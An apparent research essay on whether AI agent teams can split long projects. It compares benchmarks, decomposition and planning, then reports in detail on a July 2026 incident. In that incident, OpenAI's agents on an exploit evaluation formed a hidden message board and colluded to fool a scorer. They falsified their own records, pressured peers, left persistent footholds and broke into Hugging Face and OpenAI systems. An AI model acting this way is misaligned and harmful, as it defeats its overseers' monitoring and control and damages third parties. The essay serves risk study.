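If the 2,000-hour project consisted entirely of easily checked software work, a factor of 20 would raise the agent's 40-hour horizon to 800 hours. On the logistic curve, its chance of finishing the project would then rise from 3% to 31%. The 31% is rough, partly because Greenblatt believes horizons at high success rates are much shorter on these tasks. The factor of 20 already includes much of the benefit of hand-offs.

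MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR, gives more systematic evidence. A model has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, and the copy must match the original's output exactly, including on tests the model never sees. The 25 programs range from simple utilities to interpreters and cryptography tools. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56%, the best result at the benchmark's launch in June 2026, but every model failed on the most complex programs, according to The Decoder. The leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%, according to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 466*.

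One of the programs that Opus 4.7 rebuilt was gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. The rebuild took 14 hours and cost $251. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. In working hours, that is 7 to 57 times the roughly 12-hour horizon that METR estimated for the previous model, Opus 4.6, with its older task suite. A single success doesn't establish a horizon, but this one is consistent with Greenblatt's factor of 20.

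Since all the target programs are open source, the models may have memorised parts of them. Epoch AI tested for this and found that models rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of having memorised and failed to rebuild others that they had memorised. Memorisation therefore doesn't seem to explain most of the results, though it may have raised the scores.

### Why cheap checks matter so much

An agent working for weeks will make many mistakes. With good tests, it can catch a mistake early and fix it before other work depends on it. Greenblatt describes how agents build a test suite and then improve the software against it until the budget runs out. A bad decision wastes some time but rarely ruins the project.

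A simple model shows why the quality of the tests limits the size of the project. Suppose each change adds one working feature, and also has a chance *q* of breaking any given feature that already works. Tests catch a share *c* of the breakages, the agents repair those, and nobody finds the rest. With *n* working features, the expected net gain from a change is

$$1-(1-c)\,q\,n$$

The gain reaches zero when

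$$n=\frac{1}{(1-c)\,q}$$

If *q* is one in a thousand, a project without tests stops growing at 1,000 features, because at that size each change breaks as much as it adds. Tests that catch 90% of breakages raise the limit to 10,000, and tests that catch 99% raise it to 100,000. Adding agents gets a project to its limit sooner but doesn't raise the limit. The C compiler seems to have come close to its limit, since by the end new features and fixes frequently broke existing features despite the tests.

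Lean removes this limit almost entirely. If a change to a definition breaks an earlier proof, Lean reports it at once. An agent can also build on a theorem without trusting whoever proved it or reading the proof, which may be thousands of lines long. Someone still has to check that the definitions and the final statement mean what they should. This is easy for Fermat's theorem but takes more care for the classification, whose statement refers to 18 infinite families of groups and 26 individual ones.

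Tests also help agents coordinate, since each failing test is a job that one agent can claim. The comparison with GCC got Carlini's team working again because it split one big test into many smaller ones.

Automatic checks also help AI companies train models, because a program can score millions of practice attempts. Greenblatt thinks this effect is smaller than the benefit of agents checking their own work. The larger drop in performance seems to come between tasks that agents can check themselves and tasks that only the company can check. If so, better training on a kind of work won't give agents comparably long task horizons unless they can also test their results as they work.

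Agents can work without tests from an outside party, at least when the specification is precise. Cursor's agents never saw the test suite for SQLite, but they could check their work against the manual, which described in detail what the program should do. The goal for the browser was much vaguer, and an AI judge decided when the agents should go on.

### Work that is hard to check

Agents do much worse when nobody can write a good test of their work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) evaluated models on jobs that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results against the standards Epoch applies to its employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

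In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. No automatic test could have caught this mistake, because the experiment ran and produced numbers. A researcher would have had to notice that the token limit caused the failures.

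*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise in November with six newer models. None met the standard for employees, including the two that lead Epoch's overall index of AI capabilities. But Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right on the first try, and staff now partly automate that step.

Freelance work shows a similar problem. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs a benchmark that compares AI work on real freelance projects with what human professionals delivered. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 submitted a good-looking picture from an image generator, but the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and untextured. The center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* finds that newer models do visibly better work, but the benchmark still needs human judges.

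Task length doesn't explain these failures. A designer can make a clear chart in far less time than an engineer would need to rebuild gotree. Greenblatt saw the same contrast between projects run by one orchestrator, where the agents made months of progress on the software but only a few days to a little over a week of progress on an AI research task that called for good ideas.

These tests mostly measure single models, so a team with reviewers might do better. Cursor found that different kinds of reviewer caught different mistakes, and that reviewing cost much less than the work. But reviewers can help only if they recognise bad work. Anthropic's groups of up to 80 agents merged most of their code in the best cases but still produced unplayable games, and METR's staff judged that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful.

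For dangerous projects, then, the question is how much of the work agents can check easily. A successful break-in is easy to recognise, but it is much harder to test whether an intruder has stayed unnoticed afterwards, because it may not learn that the defenders have seen it until they shut it out. In AI research, Greenblatt counts optimised code and internal tools as easy to check, but most current research requires either expensive experiments or judgment about what to try.

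### The projects compared

In every row of this table, people chose the goal, and the agents had an existing program, manual, proof or kind of software to imitate. Most of the human times are expectations or rough guesses. For example, Greenblatt lists the compiler among projects that would take people months to years. Only the gotree figure comes from a benchmark's own estimate.

| Project | Agents | Elapsed time | Tokens, cost or size | Human time | What people supplied | What checked the result |
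|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C compiler | 16 | 2 weeks | 2.1 billion tokens, $20,000 | Months to years | Tests, parts of the design, the GCC method | Test suites and real programs |
| Browser | Hundreds | About a week | Trillions of tokens | Months for a team | Goal, roles, prompts | An AI judge |
| SQLite copy | A team of planners and workers | 4 hours to pass 73–85% of tests, longer for 100% | $1,339–10,565 | No estimate | 835-page manual, roles, prompts | AI reviewers, then hidden tests |
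| Fermat, first proof | Dozens | 11 days | 6 billion output tokens | Years | Published proof, Prove2Me, occasional priorities | Lean |
| Fermat, repeat | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 2 billion output tokens | Years without the head start | 60 statements, one-sentence route, definitions, 47 proved lemmas | Lean |
| Finite simple groups | Dozens | 24 days | 43.1 million lines | 15 people for 6 years on one part | Blueprint, continuous direction by staff | Lean |
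| gotree (MirrorCode) | One model | 14 hours | $251 | 2–17 weeks | A program to imitate | Hidden tests |

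## Whether splitting a long task needs long-horizon skill

Carlini's test suites, the SQLite manual and the list of 60 statements for Fermat's Last Theorem each gave the agents part of a plan. Without such help, somebody has to find the parts of a project, define how they fit together and revise the plan when it fails. This planning may itself be a long task that is hard to divide. If so, an agent with a 40-hour horizon can't split a 2,000-hour project into 40-hour pieces, and decomposition mainly helps agents whose horizons are already long.

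### The case that long projects divide easily

Cotra, who works at METR, argued in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (February 2026) that human work becomes easier to divide as it gets longer. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, because each action depends on what the last one revealed. An eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, has parts, but they keep affecting each other. The game's rules, for example, depend on how the graphics work. A month-long project, such as building an online shop, benefits from a design document and a list of separate jobs, and different people can build the checkout and the stock-control page at the same time. Companies nearly always split projects of several person-years.

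On this view, very few tasks are year-long in the way that fixing a simple bug is hour-long. Cotra suggests one possible exception, a mathematician who struggles with a hard conjecture for a year before a breakthrough. Agents that consistently complete 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to keep advancing a project of any size. Some would spend their 80 hours deciding what the others should do, and with good records, no agent would need to understand the whole project.

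A reader's comment on Redwood Research's blog similarly argues that once agents reach some time horizon, an orchestrator should be able to split any project into pieces of that length. The commenter guesses that eight hours is enough for most tasks. This fits Cotra's examples, in which work doesn't divide well into pieces shorter than about eight hours.

But "consistently" is a demanding condition. On the logistic curve for the 2,000-hour project, an agent that completes 80-hour tasks 80% of the time has a 50% horizon of 400 hours. One that completes them 95% of the time has a 50% horizon of about 2,400 hours, which gives it a better than even chance of completing the whole project alone. Agents with shorter horizons need tests and retries to make up for their lower reliability.

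### How many managers a project needs

Suppose the 2,000-hour project divides into 50 pieces of 40 hours, and a manager agent spends half an hour on each, writing the instructions and checking the result. Managing the project then takes 25 hours, which is within a 40-hour horizon. The same agent could manage up to 80 pieces before its own job exceeded that horizon.

Larger projects need managers of managers. If a project contains *H* hours of work, each piece takes *L* hours, and a manager spends *m* hours on each piece or each manager below it, the number of levels is

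$$\text{levels}=\left\lceil\frac{\ln(H/L)}{\ln(L/m)}\right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. A project 1,000 times larger, with 2 million hours of work, has 50,000 pieces. It needs 625 managers for the pieces, eight to manage the 625, and one at the top, so three levels are enough. Together they work about 25,000 hours, a little over 1% of the project.

This works only if an agent can finish each piece without knowing how the others turn out. Suppose the manager must also spend two minutes checking that each pair of pieces is compatible. Fifty pieces form 1,225 pairs, which would take 41 hours to check, slightly more than the agent's horizon. In the larger project, checking every pair would take 42 million hours, about 20 times as long as the project itself. A hierarchy avoids that work only when most pairs don't need checking and somebody knows which ones do.

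Management mistakes also do more damage than a worker's failure, which loses only one piece, because a bad split can waste the work on all 50. On the curve, an agent with a 40-hour horizon has about a 60% chance of completing a 25-hour management job.

### When planning takes a third of the project

Cotra doubts that the hierarchy would fully work, because people on large projects benefit from an intuitive sense of the whole that their task lists don't capture. Splitting a six-month project precisely enough for people without that sense to carry it out might take two months. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about 330 hours of planning for a 1,000-hour project.

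The share of a project that goes into planning sets a limit on what one planner can manage. If planning takes a share *f* of the total, an agent with horizon *L* can split projects of up to *L*/*f* hours:

| Planning as a share of the project | Longest project that a 40-hour agent can split |
|---|---|
| 1.25% (half an hour per 40-hour piece) | 3,200 hours |
| 5% | 800 hours |
| 10% | 400 hours |
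| 33% (Cotra's guess) | 120 hours |

By Cotra's figure, splitting a task triples the length of project an agent can take on. That gain is useful, but at the recent pace a single agent's horizon triples in about six months without splitting.

More managers could help if the planning can be divided. Cotra's 330 hours are about 13 hours for each of 25 pieces. If those are 25 separate jobs, each manager can handle three pieces, and three levels of managers can run the project with about 500 hours of planning in total. But if the right way to divide one piece depends on how the planner divides the others, the 330 hours are a single task. On the curve, a 40-hour agent has about a 14% chance of completing it.

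Cotra still thinks splitting up the work might succeed surprisingly well for many software projects, though its limits are unclear. Agents are cheap to run and will keep doing tedious work, so they can document and track what they do far more thoroughly than a human team would. They may not need a perfect split at the start if they can keep correcting it.

### What large projects require

In Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks*, Steve Newman, one of the programmers behind Google Docs, argues against the view that a large project is just a collection of smaller tasks. He compares two projects he helped lead. Writely, the early version of Google Docs, took about one person-year. Three people built it in four months, kept the entire system in their heads and fixed problems as they came up. Scalyr, a system for searching vast quantities of log data, took roughly 100 person-years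 over a decade.

Newman says the skills that were enough for Writely would have been useless, or even harmful, at Scalyr. With thousands of servers, fixing faults one by one was unsustainable. Somebody had to look at a month of incidents and find one safe change that would prevent a whole category of them. Midway through, Scalyr's largest customer left, and months of discussion led to a new strategy built on what had been a minor detail of the original design. The team then had to break a multi-year rebuild into manageable steps and test the riskiest assumptions early.

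The essay's main objection to decomposition is that it can lose what a worker learns along the way. A programmer who finishes a subtask has also learned something about the code, found a useful way to test it, or picked up a small hint that the design is wrong. Twenty such hints from different parts of the project may lead the programmer to rethink the approach. If a separate agent does each subtask and then loses its memory, no agent accumulates the hints. Even good notes may not solve this, since no single hint seems worth writing down.

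Unlike human teams, agent teams can have another instance search their saved session logs for patterns, as Anthropic's "dreaming" feature does in a simple form. Such a search would help more with the repeated incidents at Scalyr than with the change of strategy, which depended on judgment about the market as well as the code.

Newman's evidence comes from one person's career, and software companies may be harder to automate than the projects that matter for risk. A commenter who does language-model research replied that projects in that field take three to four months on average and rarely more than nine, and that even the larger ones divide well. If so, much AI research is closer in size to Writely than to Scalyr.

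Newman estimated that agents' horizons would need to double 16 times, from two hours to 100 person-years, before agents could fully automate software engineering. At seven months per doubling, this would happen around the start of 2035. Horizons have grown faster since the essay was written, in about late 2025. If they start from 40 hours and double every 3.6 months, they would reach 100 person-years in 2030. Newman would add a few years for agents to progress from a 50% success rate to full competence.

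### Factored cognition

Researchers studied the same disagreement before agents could do long tasks. Ought's relay experiments were based on factored cognition, the idea that people or machines can do sophisticated thinking by dividing it into many small, mostly independent tasks. Proponents hoped this would make AI reasoning safer, because people could inspect every step.

In a 2018 talk, Ought described how this might work. A person in an isolated workspace receives a question and has perhaps 15 minutes to answer it or send smaller questions to people in other workspaces. Each person sees only their own question and the answers that come back. People can pass each other references to large objects, such as books, instead of the full text.

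Such a system can carry out any algorithm through short tasks, so if it can't solve a problem, that is because it can't find the right procedure that way. Ought acknowledged that for some work, such as understanding a language that none of the participants speak, decomposing the task correctly is much harder than doing it in the ordinary way.

The talk's hardest example is a problem from the middle of a mathematics textbook. By then, a normal reader has solved many easier exercises and built up concepts and a sense of what usually works. People who each spend 15 minutes on the problem would have to replace that experience with explicit written steps, and Ought didn't know how to do this. Newman's twenty hints raise the same difficulty, because they also depend on learning that one person builds up over time.

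Ought proposed to solve this by using the system for its own planning. The first question would be "What approach should we take to this problem?", and the second would be what result that approach gives. With a larger budget, the system could start with the question of how to look for an approach. Like dividing Cotra's 330 hours among several managers, this works only if planning can be divided too. Ought could also tolerate very wasteful decompositions because it planned to train a model to imitate the final answers without running all the steps, whereas a team of agents has to run every step.

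The experiments gave only partial support. Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge claims about film reviews without reading the reviews. Experts read each review in full and divided the argument for a claim into steps, supported by short quotations. Other experts added quotations against it. Each judge saw one step, and the system accepted a claim only if every step passed.

Judges who saw only the claim did no better than chance. With two levels of argument, the system accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only one of 25 false ones, an accuracy of 69%. But the researchers chose the cut-offs for combining the judges' answers after seeing the data, and other settings reduced accuracy to between 55% and 59%.

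Many failures occurred because the relevant context was spread over the whole review. One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. In the quotations, the critic called them "kids" and "brats", and only the rest of the review made clear that this meant immature adults. The experts also found it difficult to split the arguments, although they had read everything. Their mistakes in building the arguments contributed to 8 of the 12 cases in which the system wrongly rejected a true claim under one setting.

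Early tests with language models used easier problems. EleutherAI found that GPT-3 could do some toy arithmetic tasks only by decomposing them. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, an Anthropic paper, reports that models answered questions well when separate contexts handled the parts. Neither result is much evidence about projects whose parts nobody knows in advance.

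### Testing the plan separately from the work

Newer benchmarks score plans separately from execution, to distinguish a failure to plan from a failure to carry out a good plan. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models either to write a complete plan before starting a task or to choose the next one to three actions, given what had happened so far. The table shows the share of answers that an AI judge marked correct for six of the models.

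| Model | Complete plan | Next actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | 58% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 77% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 75% | 77% |

Every model did worse at complete plans, but the gap shrank from 38 percentage points for GPT-4o to 3 for GPT-5. Planning ahead seems to be a separate weakness that newer models are overcoming. GPT-5's planning was still fragile, and its score for complete plans fell by 22 points when the researchers added irrelevant tools to the ones it could choose from. When a task lacked essential information, GPT-5 recognised that it was impossible only 40% of the time. A manager agent with that weakness would often assign other agents work that they couldn't finish.

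These plans cover minutes or hours of tool use, so they tell us little about splitting a year of work. A single planning score may also hide important differences, since *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) identifies two planning abilities that respond differently to larger models and to written reasoning.

*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* studied how agents fail as tasks get longer. For web browsing and robot control, it made longer tasks by joining several independent ones. As the tasks grew, GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet soon went from partial success to almost complete failure, and errors in dividing up the work became one of the main causes. When these errors came early, they were hard to undo because later steps built on them. A manager could have given each original task to a different instance, but only if it recognised where one task ended and the next began.

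### Planning experiments for someone else to run

AI research allows a better test, because a planner can see results and change course. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a planner model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. The planner never sees the code. It has 40 hours on one H100 chip to get the best score it can on each of eight research tasks. Human experts, at least two per task, worked under the same conditions, and their best attempt on each task became the baseline.

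Claude Opus 5.5 matched that baseline with 2.3 times less computation (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). This measure of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, slightly faster than task horizons have grown recently.

Splitting the planning from the work didn't seem to hurt efficiency. Opus 4.8 was 0.80 times as efficient as the experts when it did both jobs as one agent, and 0.84 times as efficient when it planned for a separate copy. That difference is well within the margin of error. The split version cost almost twice as much. This is direct evidence that a planner can direct research without knowing how the worker does it, at least at this scale.

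The tasks suited planning by trial, since each had a clear goal and a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the score and the scoring method on four of them, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop could be chance. Models were also worse than the experts at judging whether an improvement was real. None of the 540 final submissions the researchers classified contained a component new to the literature.

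Kanke (2026), in *rTaste*, left more of the choice to the agents. Six models read seven recent papers on language processing, proposed five small experiments for each and ranked them. A separate agent then tried to run all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, so Kanke could see what the planner would have missed. AI auditors judged 194 of them sound, valuable and new.

The agents were much better at proposing experiments than at choosing between them. Their top choice matched the auditors' favourite more often than a random pick did, but there was no evidence that it did better than the experiment they had written down first. Teams with two proposers, a critic and a leader cost more without clearly producing better proposals. Running every experiment is practical when each takes at most 45 minutes on one chip, but a manager with 25 possible directions, each needing weeks of work,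 has to choose between them.

AI companies seem to see the same weakness. Kanke cites a METR risk assessment that found no evidence that any of four leading companies relied on agents to set research agendas or decide budgets.

### Ways around the planning problem

Agents can sometimes follow an existing plan instead of inventing one. Ought's *Factored Cognition* uses the term "recipe" for a program that describes how to break down a task, and any number of copies can follow the same recipe. If an expert spends 330 hours on a recipe and agents use it for 100 similar projects, planning takes 3.3 hours per project. The large proofs in Lean benefited from existing plans, because mathematicians had published the steps long before.

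The risk depends heavily on whether someone supplies the plan. A malicious person with expertise could do the planning and leave the rest to agents with modest horizons. Agents acting against everyone's wishes would have to find a plan in the literature or make one. A ready-made plan also works better for projects that repeat similar steps, such as copying a model onto one computer after another, than for a long intrusion into a particular network.

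Agents can also try many plans and keep one that works. If a 40-hour agent on Cotra's 1,000-hour project produces a workable plan 14% of the time, independently on each attempt, it needs about seven plans on average, or 2,400 hours of planning. If the flaws in a bad plan show after 20 hours of work, the failed plans add about 120 hours, and the whole project takes about 3,500 hours. If the flaws show only after 500 hours, the total rises to about 6,500. An organisation with spare chips might have enough computing power for either. But the attempts may not be independent, since copies of one model tend to make the same choices, and the flaws in some bad plans never show.

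Planning skill may also improve along with the horizon, as the results from Sun and colleagues and from Jaffe and Sherburn suggest. If planning always takes a third of a project, agents will be able to split projects about three times as long as their horizon. Decomposition would then let them complete dangerous projects some months earlier than their horizon alone would allow. If planning's share falls as projects get longer, as Cotra's examples suggest, there may be a horizon beyond which agents can suddenly manage projects of almost any length. Newman's experience suggests that the share rises instead, because large projects need kinds of planning that small ones don't.

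### Evidence that would settle it

The most useful experiment would give several teams of agents the same long, unfamiliar project and vary only the plan. One team would receive a human expert's plan, and another would make its own. If only the first succeeded, planning would be the bottleneck. Researchers could also give the agents' plan to human workers, to see whether a failure came from the plan or from the agents carrying it out. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) already scores plan quality separately from how closely an agent follows the plan, on tasks such as web browsing and fixing bugs.

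Repeating the experiment with projects of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 hours would show whether planning takes a smaller or larger share as projects grow. The experiment could also test Newman's objection by having some teams keep each worker's full context for later tasks while others start every task with a fresh instance. If the lost learning matters as much as Newman thinks, the fresh-instance teams should fall further behind on longer projects, especially if the requirements change halfway through.

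Companies' published projects can't show whether splitting a long task needs long-horizon skill, because people usually supplied much of the plan and several things changed between runs. A fairly cheap first test would be to repeat Anthropic's second proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without the list of milestones. This would still be an easy case, since the model's training data probably includes many descriptions of the proof.

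## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026 about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents worked on a several-day project that no human had planned. They were supposed to be working separately, but they found a way to communicate, divided up the work and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The incident is a rough test, outside a designed experiment, of the argument that speed, parallel copies and task decomposition can substitute for long task horizons.

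From 7 July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent has to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and some of those were probably impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, noticed signs of other agents in a service they all used, and turned that service into a message board. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks discussed there.

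Two METR researchers and Greenblatt of Redwood Research investigated the attack at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) count more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July. About 700 of the 1,200 agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

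### How the agents organised themselves

Within hours, the agents had worked out the correct answers to their tasks. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they got each answer. They worked together to fool that check, and attacked Hugging Face mainly hoping to learn how the scorer worked.

About ten hours after the board started, its founder passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget. The newcomer became the main coordinator. It split the problem into three broad approaches and sent other agents hundreds of assignments, roughly 10% of all those on the board during its active periods. Recipients often passed parts of their work to other agents. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received an assignment derived from one of the coordinator's.

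The agents were organised much more loosely than an orchestrator with workers. The coordinator's share of assignments fell from about 20% on 9 July to about 5% on 11 July, as other agents took over directing the attack. Many agents also joined without orders. An AI classifier examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour and identified an assignment or a division of labour as a motive for only 25. Over 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board took part. Copies of a model tend to make the same choices, which probably helps explain why the agents converged so quickly.

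The agents also developed rules for shared work. They named owners for jobs, asked others to hold off, and let them veto risky steps. In one case the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate looked up how long agents had waited in an earlier case, announced a countdown, and replaced the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and accepted the replacement.

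The rules didn't always work. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal, then went ahead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) includes a complaint from an agent whose work was stuck behind another agent's programs and whose requests to pause them had gone unanswered. The agents still coordinated well enough to keep several large projects going at once, with no human to settle disputes.

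### How long individual agents ran

OpenAI gave the agents different budgets, and many ran for several days. OpenAI redacted the exact budgets, but the dated events in the investigators' account show the minimum time that some of the important agents ran. Times are approximate and in UTC.

| Agent | First dated action | Last dated action | Minimum span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder of the board | 8 July, 23:00 | 9 July, after 17:00 | 18 hours |
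| Main coordinator | 9 July, 09:00 | 11 July, after 04:40 | 43 hours |
| Agent that first gained access to Hugging Face | 10 July, 09:40 | 11 July, 04:40 | 19 hours |
| A leading coordinator of the attack | 11 July, 16:00 | 12 July, 01:30 | 9 hours |
| The board as a whole | 8 July, 23:00 | End of 13 July | 121 hours |

The board's recorded activity lasted at most about three times as long as the main coordinator's run. The project therefore outlasted its agents, but by much less than the factor of fifty in the example of a 2,000-hour project and a 40-hour horizon. The agents were not short-lived, since 43 hours at five times human speed, with no waiting, is enough for about 215 hours of expert work.

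Neither model has a reliable task-horizon estimate to compare with these spans, because cheating undermined METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol and nobody has published a figure for the internal model. The incident therefore can't show how far a group of agents can exceed the task horizon of its individual members.

### Work that passed from agent to agent

Different agents carried out successive steps of the attack. On the morning of 9 July, the founder of the board noticed a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anyone could get access. A day later, another agent found a first way to get access and posted it. Early on 11 July, the same agent got further in, a second agent reproduced the result, and a third set up a place on the board to organise the work. The share of agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90%.

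That afternoon, another agent ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI says the agents took less than 13 hours to go from controlling a single worker to having administrator-level access across several clusters of machines.

Each agent could start from the furthest point any other agent had reached, as in the ten-step problem where copies share every success. The steps were also easy to check.

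OpenAI's technical report leaves some doubt about how much the group of agents contributed. It attributes the main chain of the break-in to "an instance" of the internal model, whereas Wijk and colleagues trace important steps to separate agents. The phrase may just be loose wording, but if one agent did most of the difficult work, the others contributed less than their number suggests.

A smaller project gives clearer evidence of hand-offs. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it normally can't observe the scorer. On 9 July, one agent proposed leaving behind something that would report to the board after submission. A few agents near the end of their budgets showed that this could work, but the effort then faded.

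The main coordinator revived the project and assigned it to several agents, telling them to recruit others that would soon finish. The recruits made many failed attempts on 10 July. Early on 11 July, one of them sent back a detail of how the scorer ran, with substantial technical help from about half a dozen agents. By then the idea was two days old and had changed owner several times, and many of the runs that had contributed to it had ended.

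Agents running one model could also continue the work of agents running another. According to OpenAI, on 19 July agents running a different internal model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems. Stopping the original agents would not have prevented this.

Deleting records wasn't enough either. OpenAI had erased an earlier message board when it rebuilt the shared service in early July, but agents created a new one within days. The internal model had trained while the earlier board existed, so it may have learned the habit even though the notes were gone.

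### Experiments that a lone agent could not run

Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even very long-lived agents of similar capability probably could not have reached alone. The agents built easier versions of many test programs, learned something about the scorer, developed tools for falsifying parts of their own records, and maintained shared internet access and monitoring.

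The strongest support for this judgement comes from experiments that put an agent's own task or run at risk. Some agents tried to take down the program they were supposed to attack, to see whether an easier version would replace it. If it didn't, they would almost certainly fail. Recruiters looked for agents with little budget left and pressured them. They told one agent that it had already lost its chance of a good score, but that the result of its experiment could help hundreds of others.

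In another case, an agent agreed to try something that might crash it permanently, and never reported back. Its transcript ends right after the experiment. Within about ten minutes, the other agents began warning everyone not to repeat the experiment. A lone agent that tried the same thing would have stopped running and learned nothing.

These examples support the claim that a group can do what its members can't, but they provide little evidence about whether a group can replace a long horizon. Even an agent with an unlimited horizon couldn't observe what happened after its own run ended. The group's advantage comes from having spare copies, which would help most in projects where a failed attempt destroys the agent that makes it, including some attacks on defended systems.

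Wijk and colleagues qualify this judgement in a note. Without more experiments, they can't say how difficult some of the milestones were, or how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. They are more confident that a lone agent could not have done certain experiments.

### How well the incident supports the argument

The best evidence that speed, parallel copies and task decomposition can substitute for long task horizons is that the work continued after individual runs ended. Agents wrote down what they had found, other agents picked it up, and new coordinators appeared without anybody appointing them. OpenAI similarly concludes that pooled work took the agents "well beyond what any individual agent might achieve alone".

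But these agents were already strong, and OpenAI had trained the internal model for persistence and for working with other agents. Agents with more room to reason were also more likely to find and join the board, so the participants were not typical of the tens of thousands launched. We therefore can't conclude from this attack that a larger number of weaker agents could have done the same.

The group also depended on its coordinators, though it is unclear how much. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that an AI classifier had identified as the attack's most important coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an external process ended the runs. Activity related to Hugging Face then dropped sharply, but the loss of the coordinators may not have been the main cause, because many ordinary participants stopped at the same time and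 the attack had produced little useful information about the scorer.

Losing the coordinators weakened the project, but some work continued. According to OpenAI, agents downloaded more private data later on 12 July. On 13 July a new coordinator introduced digital signatures so that agents could prove who had sent an instruction, and agents gained administrator access to OpenAI's shared service.

The group failed at its central aims. By 13 July it had not found a general way to fool the scorer, put its easier test programs in place, or erased the evidence in its past records. The main coordinator hoped that Hugging Face might host part of the evaluation, but the agents it sent to look found no sign of this.

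The agents' whole project was meant to get around a check that didn't exist. The public version of ExploitGym checks how an agent obtained its answer, but OpenAI's version didn't, so an agent could have passed by submitting the answer that the group had worked out in the first few hours. More than a thousand agents instead spent days on the project, and OpenAI says it didn't improve their scores.

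The agents' successes and failures followed the same pattern as those in the software and proof projects. The agents did well at breaking into computers, where each step gave an immediate result, but badly at fooling the scorer, where they got almost no feedback. Adding agents sped up the work but didn't correct the false belief behind it.

That is only partly reassuring, because Hugging Face suffered a serious break-in even though the attack did nothing for the agents' final goal. A group with a poor overall plan can still do a lot of damage if its intermediate steps are easy to check.

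### Limits of the investigation

The investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July. The formal scope began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier message boards in training and the later break-in at OpenAI.

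OpenAI also selected the data. On the first two visits, the investigators worked with up to 285 transcripts, which OpenAI later estimated contained about 30% of the relevant activity. By the end they had about 1,300, and Wijk and colleagues believe these cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the main board. This makes the counts of agents and messages fairly reliable. But the final search selected agents that had used the board, so it provides no comparison group. The most useful comparison would be with agents that had the same model, tasks and budgets but never found the board.

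Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to AI agents. These agents, which ran mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues caught several errors and expect that others remain. They also worry that the AI summaries made the attacking agents' work look more impressive and better coordinated than it was. That would bias the evidence in favour of the argument that speed, parallel copies and task decomposition can substitute for long task horizons.

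Two of the AI searches were for large joint projects and sophisticated team structures, but the investigators didn't have time to read much of the resulting analysis. They also couldn't run the internal model to test directly what one agent could do alone, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident.

OpenAI was allowed to redact the report, but Wijk and colleagues state that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions. For the question of substitutes, the most serious gap is that the report doesn't give the size of the agents' budgets, so nobody outside OpenAI can compare the length of the project with what one agent had the resources to do.

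### Cotra's assessment and the replies

Cotra, one of the investigators, had expected a few separate escapes but found over a thousand agents working on projects that lasted several agent lifetimes. In Cotra's personal assessment, the incident felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover, compared with the cheating known six months earlier. Cotra thinks that within six months of the report, by late February 2027, agents will probably be able to set up a lasting covert operation inside an AI company. Such an operation could then draw in newer models and gradually take control of the company's AI development.

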